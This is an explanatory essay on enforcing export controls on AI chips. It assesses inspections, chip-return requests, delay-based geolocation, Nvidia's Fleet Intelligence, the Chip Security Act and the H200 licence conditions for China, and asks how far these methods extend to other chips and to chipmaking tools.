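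An inspector at a data centre also works from a sample. If 200 of the 2,000 processors in Malaysia are missing, a random sample of 30 has about a 96 per cent chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.9³⁰). If only 20 are missing, the chance falls to about 26 per cent. The inspector has to choose which serial numbers to check, and needs a reliable list to choose from. BIS's export filings show what a company has bought over time, which may differ from what is in the building today. BIS already requires inventory logs and twice-yearly reports from data centres in one of its trusted-buyer programmes, and it could require the same of others.

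Inspectors can also be fooled by non-working copies of servers. In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. The defendants allegedly staged such copies for inspectors after the real servers had left. Counting boxes and reading labels is not enough to detect this kind of swap. Avellar and Grunewald recommend checking that the equipment works and looking for signs of tampering. A stronger but slower test is to switch on a sample of the chips and verify each one's identity using a secret key stored inside it.

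Inspecting chips by video costs less than sending auditors to a data centre. The International Atomic Energy Agency uses sealed cameras to monitor nuclear material, and United Nations inspectors once used remote-controlled cameras at missile test stands in Iraq. A data centre could install fixed cameras that record one another, or an employee could carry a camera along a route chosen by the auditor. The main new risk is that the video could be faked by computer. An auditor can make this harder by asking staff to do something unexpected, such as open a particular rack or hold up a code.

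Iraq also shows the risk of checking only the places a buyer declares. The agency's early inspections focused on declared facilities and missed a secret nuclear weapons programme. Similarly, even a perfect inspection of the Malaysian data centre would not help inspectors find chips that a reseller never reported.

### Asking for a chip back

BIS could instead choose a serial number at random and tell the owner to send that chip to a nearby American embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. A smuggler who had resold the chip would have to get it back from the new owner in that time.

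Data centres can remove chips without much trouble. In one group of 1,056 Nvidia A100 and H100 processors, operators replaced about 0.45 per cent a year because of faults. At that rate, a data centre with 2,000 processors would replace about nine a year. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that BIS could also lend the owner a spare while staff examine the chip.

A few requests would catch large diversions but often miss small ones. Five requests a year would have a 97 per cent chance of including at least one missing chip if half the chips were missing, but only a 41 per cent chance if a tenth were.

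Meeting the deadline doesn't quite prove where the chip was, since it could be flown from southern China to Singapore in about four hours. BIS could reduce this risk by requiring owners to use an established courier, whose records would show where the parcel started. BIS would also need a central register of owners, secure storage at its posts abroad, and staff who can recognise a chip with a false serial number. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few high-risk places, such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

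### How a signal's delay limits distance

Delay-based location uses a trusted server at a known place, called a landmark. The landmark sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with its secret key, and the landmark measures how long the answer takes. The signature shows which chip replied. The time limits how far away it can be, because no signal travels faster than light:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

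Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, or 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a landmark in Singapore receives a chip's reply 4 milliseconds after sending a request, the signal has travelled at most 800 kilometres out and back, so the chip is at most 400 kilometres away. Even if the signal travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum, the limit would be 600 kilometres. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 20 milliseconds through fibre.

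A fast answer can prove that a chip is near a landmark, but a slow one can't prove that the chip has been smuggled. Cables take indirect routes, network equipment adds delay, and the chip needs time to compute its signature. On a bad connection, a chip just across the strait in Malaysia might take 25 milliseconds to answer, and a chip in Hainan could take just as long.

The test is harder near borders. Hanoi is less than 150 kilometres from China, so a landmark there would need to receive a chip's reply within about 1.3 milliseconds to rule out that the chip is in China. Avellar and Grunewald recommend dense networks of landmarks near places where smuggling is likely.

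An owner can hide a chip's location by delaying its replies, but a long delay should raise suspicion. An owner could also use an unusually fast private line to make a distant chip look closer. This can fool a system that estimates distance from ordinary internet delays, but not one that assumes only that signals can't travel faster than light. Someone who took over the landmark could falsify the measurement, and someone who extracted the chip's key could have another machine answer from the permitted place.

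The cost is small for a company of Nvidia's size. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the chip's internal software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. Researchers have built a basic version of the system for the H100. But a chip can't respond while it is in a crate or a warehouse, so the method wouldn't reveal diversion on the way to the data centre until someone noticed that the chip had never come online.

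### Nvidia's location software

Nvidia announced software of this kind in December 2025 and now calls it Fleet Intelligence. It can estimate a chip's location from the communication delay between the chip and Nvidia's servers, about as accurately as an internet address would, according to PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*. That may be accurate enough to identify the country but not the building.

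The owner installs a small program on each server, and the program sends readings such as power use, temperature and errors to Nvidia. Nvidia says that the program cannot change the server's settings and that customers can inspect its source code. The newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips can also prove cryptographically that they are genuine and that nobody has altered their configuration. The program monitors older Hopper chips, including the H100 and H200, but does not offer this proof for them.

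The program was optional at first, and a smuggler had no reason to install it. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would make the program mandatory for "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, outside the United States. The software already covered more than 100,000 data-centre processors, and Nvidia said it would continue checking customers' sites.

The requirement could help BIS find missing chips, but how well it works depends on details Nvidia hasn't given. Nvidia set no timetable and didn't say how it would verify locations during audits, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that Nvidia has announced no penalties. If a customer can remove the program and still buy more chips, the requirement will achieve little.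 The announcement also leaves out foreign companies that buy chips for their own use and resellers that never switch the chips on.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would legally require some form of checking. Members of Congress introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026. The Super Micro charges a week earlier gave the bill a decisive push, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026).

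Under the committee's version, the Commerce Department would have up to one year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips that companies export, re-export or transfer abroad. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks on whether a chip had gone to a forbidden destination. Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users, according to *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, a Reuters report in The Standard.

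The Reuters report also says chipmakers would have to track locations, but the March text gave the Commerce Department options including signal-based location and periodic inspections. ZDNet Korea reports that the department could accept companies' existing security practices and waive some requirements if they threatened American competitiveness. The bill could therefore lead to a worldwide network of landmarks for locating chips, or to little more than regular inventory checks.

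Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" inspections need not be random or at short notice. An owner who knows the date can borrow chips to show inspectors or prepare a story. Rehman is a blogger who admits to having no legal experience, but the objection is sound. The Commerce Department could address it by requiring surprise visits. Rehman also considers a year too long to wait.

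As of 5 December 2026, the Act is not law. Like the MATCH Act, it is due to go into the final defence bill, which Congress has not yet passed. Eastland reports that the latest version would require location tracking or inventory monitoring, so it appears to keep the choice. If the president signs the bill in late December, the department's deadline will fall in late December 2027.

The chip industry has opposed the bill. In the *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), the president of the Semiconductor Industry Association called the proposed mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" and warned that they could undermine trust in American chips. In a joint letter, the technology trade group CCIA and several other associations asked Congress to have government and industry engineers evaluate the technology before requiring it.

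The claim that tracking may be infeasible has become harder to defend. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not confirm his account. But about two weeks later, Nvidia began promoting its own software as a way to combat smuggling.

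The security objection is more serious. Any extra code that communicates with an outside server gives attackers another way in, and foreign buyers may fear that the US government could use the same channel to switch off their chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling* reports that China's cybersecurity regulator has summoned Nvidia to answer questions about such functions. In December 2025, Nvidia said that its processors have no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors. The Act would not require a kill switch, and Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that it would let the government locate a diverted chip but not disable it. Foster plans to propose a stricter law next year that would require an advanced chip to verify a licence before it could connect.

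Privacy depends on how much data the system collects. A landmark needs only a signed answer and a time. Nvidia's software also collects readings on how hard each chip is working, which someone could use to estimate how busy a data centre is. If a law required only the signed answer, customers would reveal much less about their business.

The effect of tracking on sales is hard to predict. Dataquest's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, an opinion piece, argues that tracking would make buyers doubt American chips and that Congress should give BIS more money and staff instead. More inspectors would help, but they would still need to know where to look. CSET found in September that a signal-based system would be the cheapest of the bill's options, Infobae reports. Most buyers currently have few alternatives to Nvidia, though this could change as Huawei's chips improve.

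### Checking customers and rented computing

Exporters already collect a customer's name, address and financial statements to establish who holds the chips. For high-risk sales, Avellar and Grunewald would have them also collect the names of the customer's real owners and senior managers, and the addresses of its data centres. Commercial software would then search for links to restricted companies. It can find a shared director much faster than a person can, but only if its records are complete.

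An independent auditor could then confirm that the exporter had carried out the checks properly. BIS has no system for accrediting such auditors, so it would have to create one. It would also have to compare the auditors' reports with its own shipping records, because an exporter could avoid scrutiny by leaving a customer out. If exporters choose and pay their auditors, a strict auditor may lose business to a lenient one. BIS could limit this risk by assigning auditors itself or removing those that miss obvious problems.

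For rented computing, the auditor examines allocation logs and bills. The cloud provider calculates how much work each customer's chips have done:

total operations = peak operations per second × share of peak used × seconds × number of chips

An H100 can perform about 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. A customer who uses 1,000 of them for 30 days at 40 per cent of that peak performs about 10²⁴ operations. This takes 720,000 chip-hours, around a quarter of what DeepSeek reported for training its V3 model.

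The November 2026 rule on data centres limits the computing power available to restricted companies, regardless of how much they use in a month. An auditor therefore needs to know how many chips those companies could use at once. The logs can show this too, and they are harder to forge consistently than one signed statement because they have to match bills, electricity use and other customers' records. A customer that splits its work among several providers could still escape notice unless the providers share information.

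The total amount of computing doesn't show its purpose, but software can try to recognise the type of work from patterns in power use, memory traffic and network traffic. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model. Those tests involved cooperative users, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against users who disguise their work. Electricity readings alone can't distinguish AI training from climate simulation or other heavy computing.

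Even a perfect classifier of this kind would only distinguish AI training from other work. An army and a shop can both train an image-recognition model, and their chips would do almost the same arithmetic. To tell the two uses apart, an auditor would probably have to examine the data, the program or the finished model, which customers have good reasons to keep secret. Some weapons work also needs too little computing to stand out. Avellar and Grunewald therefore treat checks on use as one layer of enforcement and don't expect them to stop the most determined users.

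### The H200 licences for China

These difficulties matter most for the licences to sell Nvidia's H200 to China. On 15 January 2026, BIS replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory speed below 6,500 gigabytes per second, if the exporter meets a list of conditions (Federal Register, 2026). The H200 and AMD's MI325X both qualify.

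Before each shipment, an independent laboratory located and headquartered in the United States has to confirm the chips' performance. The laboratory must have no financial interest in the sale beyond its fee. It can test a representative sample, but it must choose the sample itself. The exporter then sends the results to BIS.

Other conditions protect supplies for American customers. The exporter must show that the sales will not delay orders in the United States or take foundry capacity away from users there, and must keep within the limit of half the American volume. The main conditions on the buyer and the use are:

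- The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military, military-intelligence or weapons-related uses, and that no restricted party will get remote access.
- The buyer must describe how it checks its customers and how it protects the site physically.
- The exporter must list any intended remote users from China, Russia and six other places, including companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent there.
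- A buyer that rents out computing must not give trained models to users missing from the application unless BIS agrees.

The laboratory test is the strongest of these checks, but it measures only how fast an H200 is before it leaves the United States, which is the easiest thing to verify. It doesn't show what happens to the chip in China. For everything else, BIS depends mostly on what the buyer tells the exporter. BIS says in the rule that it will routinely confirm parts of the certification by whatever methods it considers appropriate, but the rule doesn't require inspections or location software after delivery.

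Location software would help less in China than it does in Malaysia, because the chips are allowed to be in China. An extra kilometre of fibre adds only a hundredth of a millisecond to a round trip, too little to distinguish an approved company's building from a military laboratory in the same city. An inspector could check the building, but American officials need the Chinese government's cooperation to visit. Even a chip in the right rack could be working for an unapproved remote user. Checking the chip also wouldn't reveal whether an employee had copied a trained model onto a disk.

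The written conditions still have some value because BIS can compare the buyer's statements with intelligence or procurement records, and an exporter that learns of a false statement can't easily keep selling. But enforcement still depends largely on what the exporter knew.

According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026. Tencent could buy 150,000 and Alibaba half as many. The Pentagon now lists both firms as Chinese military companies. Some other approved companies had ties to blacklisted firms or to suppliers of the Chinese military. None of the chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia has since halted H200 shipments to China, so the conditions on these sales have hardly been tested in practice.

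### Ordinary chips and chipmaking tools

Avellar and Grunewald considered only AI chips. The table gives a rough judgement of how far the same methods could work for other goods.

| Method | Ordinary chips | Chipmaking tools |
|---|---|---|
| Document tracing | Yes, mostly by batch | Yes |
| Site inspection | Only for a distributor's stock or large orders | Yes |
| Random return request | No | No |
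| Signal delay | No, except perhaps for some server processors | Only with added hardware and a network connection |
| Audit of customer checks | Yes | Yes |
| Audit of rented computing | Only for rented servers | No, though production records could play a similar part |

A voltage regulator has no network connection and no secret key, and often no serial number of its own. It may cost less than a dollar, and a manufacturer may sell millions of them. Nobody will send an inspector abroad to find one, and an inspector can't visit one that a factory has soldered inside a missile. Some server processors can prove their identity cryptographically, so a delay check might work for them, but someone would have to build and run the system for a much cheaper product. For most ordinary chips, governments can realistically check only the paperwork and the customers.

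Chipmaking tools are much easier to find than chips. A lithography machine weighs many tonnes, has its own serial number, and takes weeks to move and set up again. The manufacturer's engineers often visit it, so a licence could require them to report its location. A device that disabled the machine after a move might also be practical, although factories dislike connecting their equipment to outside networks.

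Checking what a lithography machine makes is harder than checking where it is. An inspector who finds an immersion machine in the right building still has to learn whether it is printing 28-nanometre car chips or 7-nanometre processors, which the same machine can print using several exposures. The masks, the machine's logs and the partly finished wafers could show this, but they would also reveal some of the factory's most valuable secrets. A factory that makes both could also make only 28-nanometre chips on the day of a visit, so the inspector would need months of production records and some way to confirm that they were complete.
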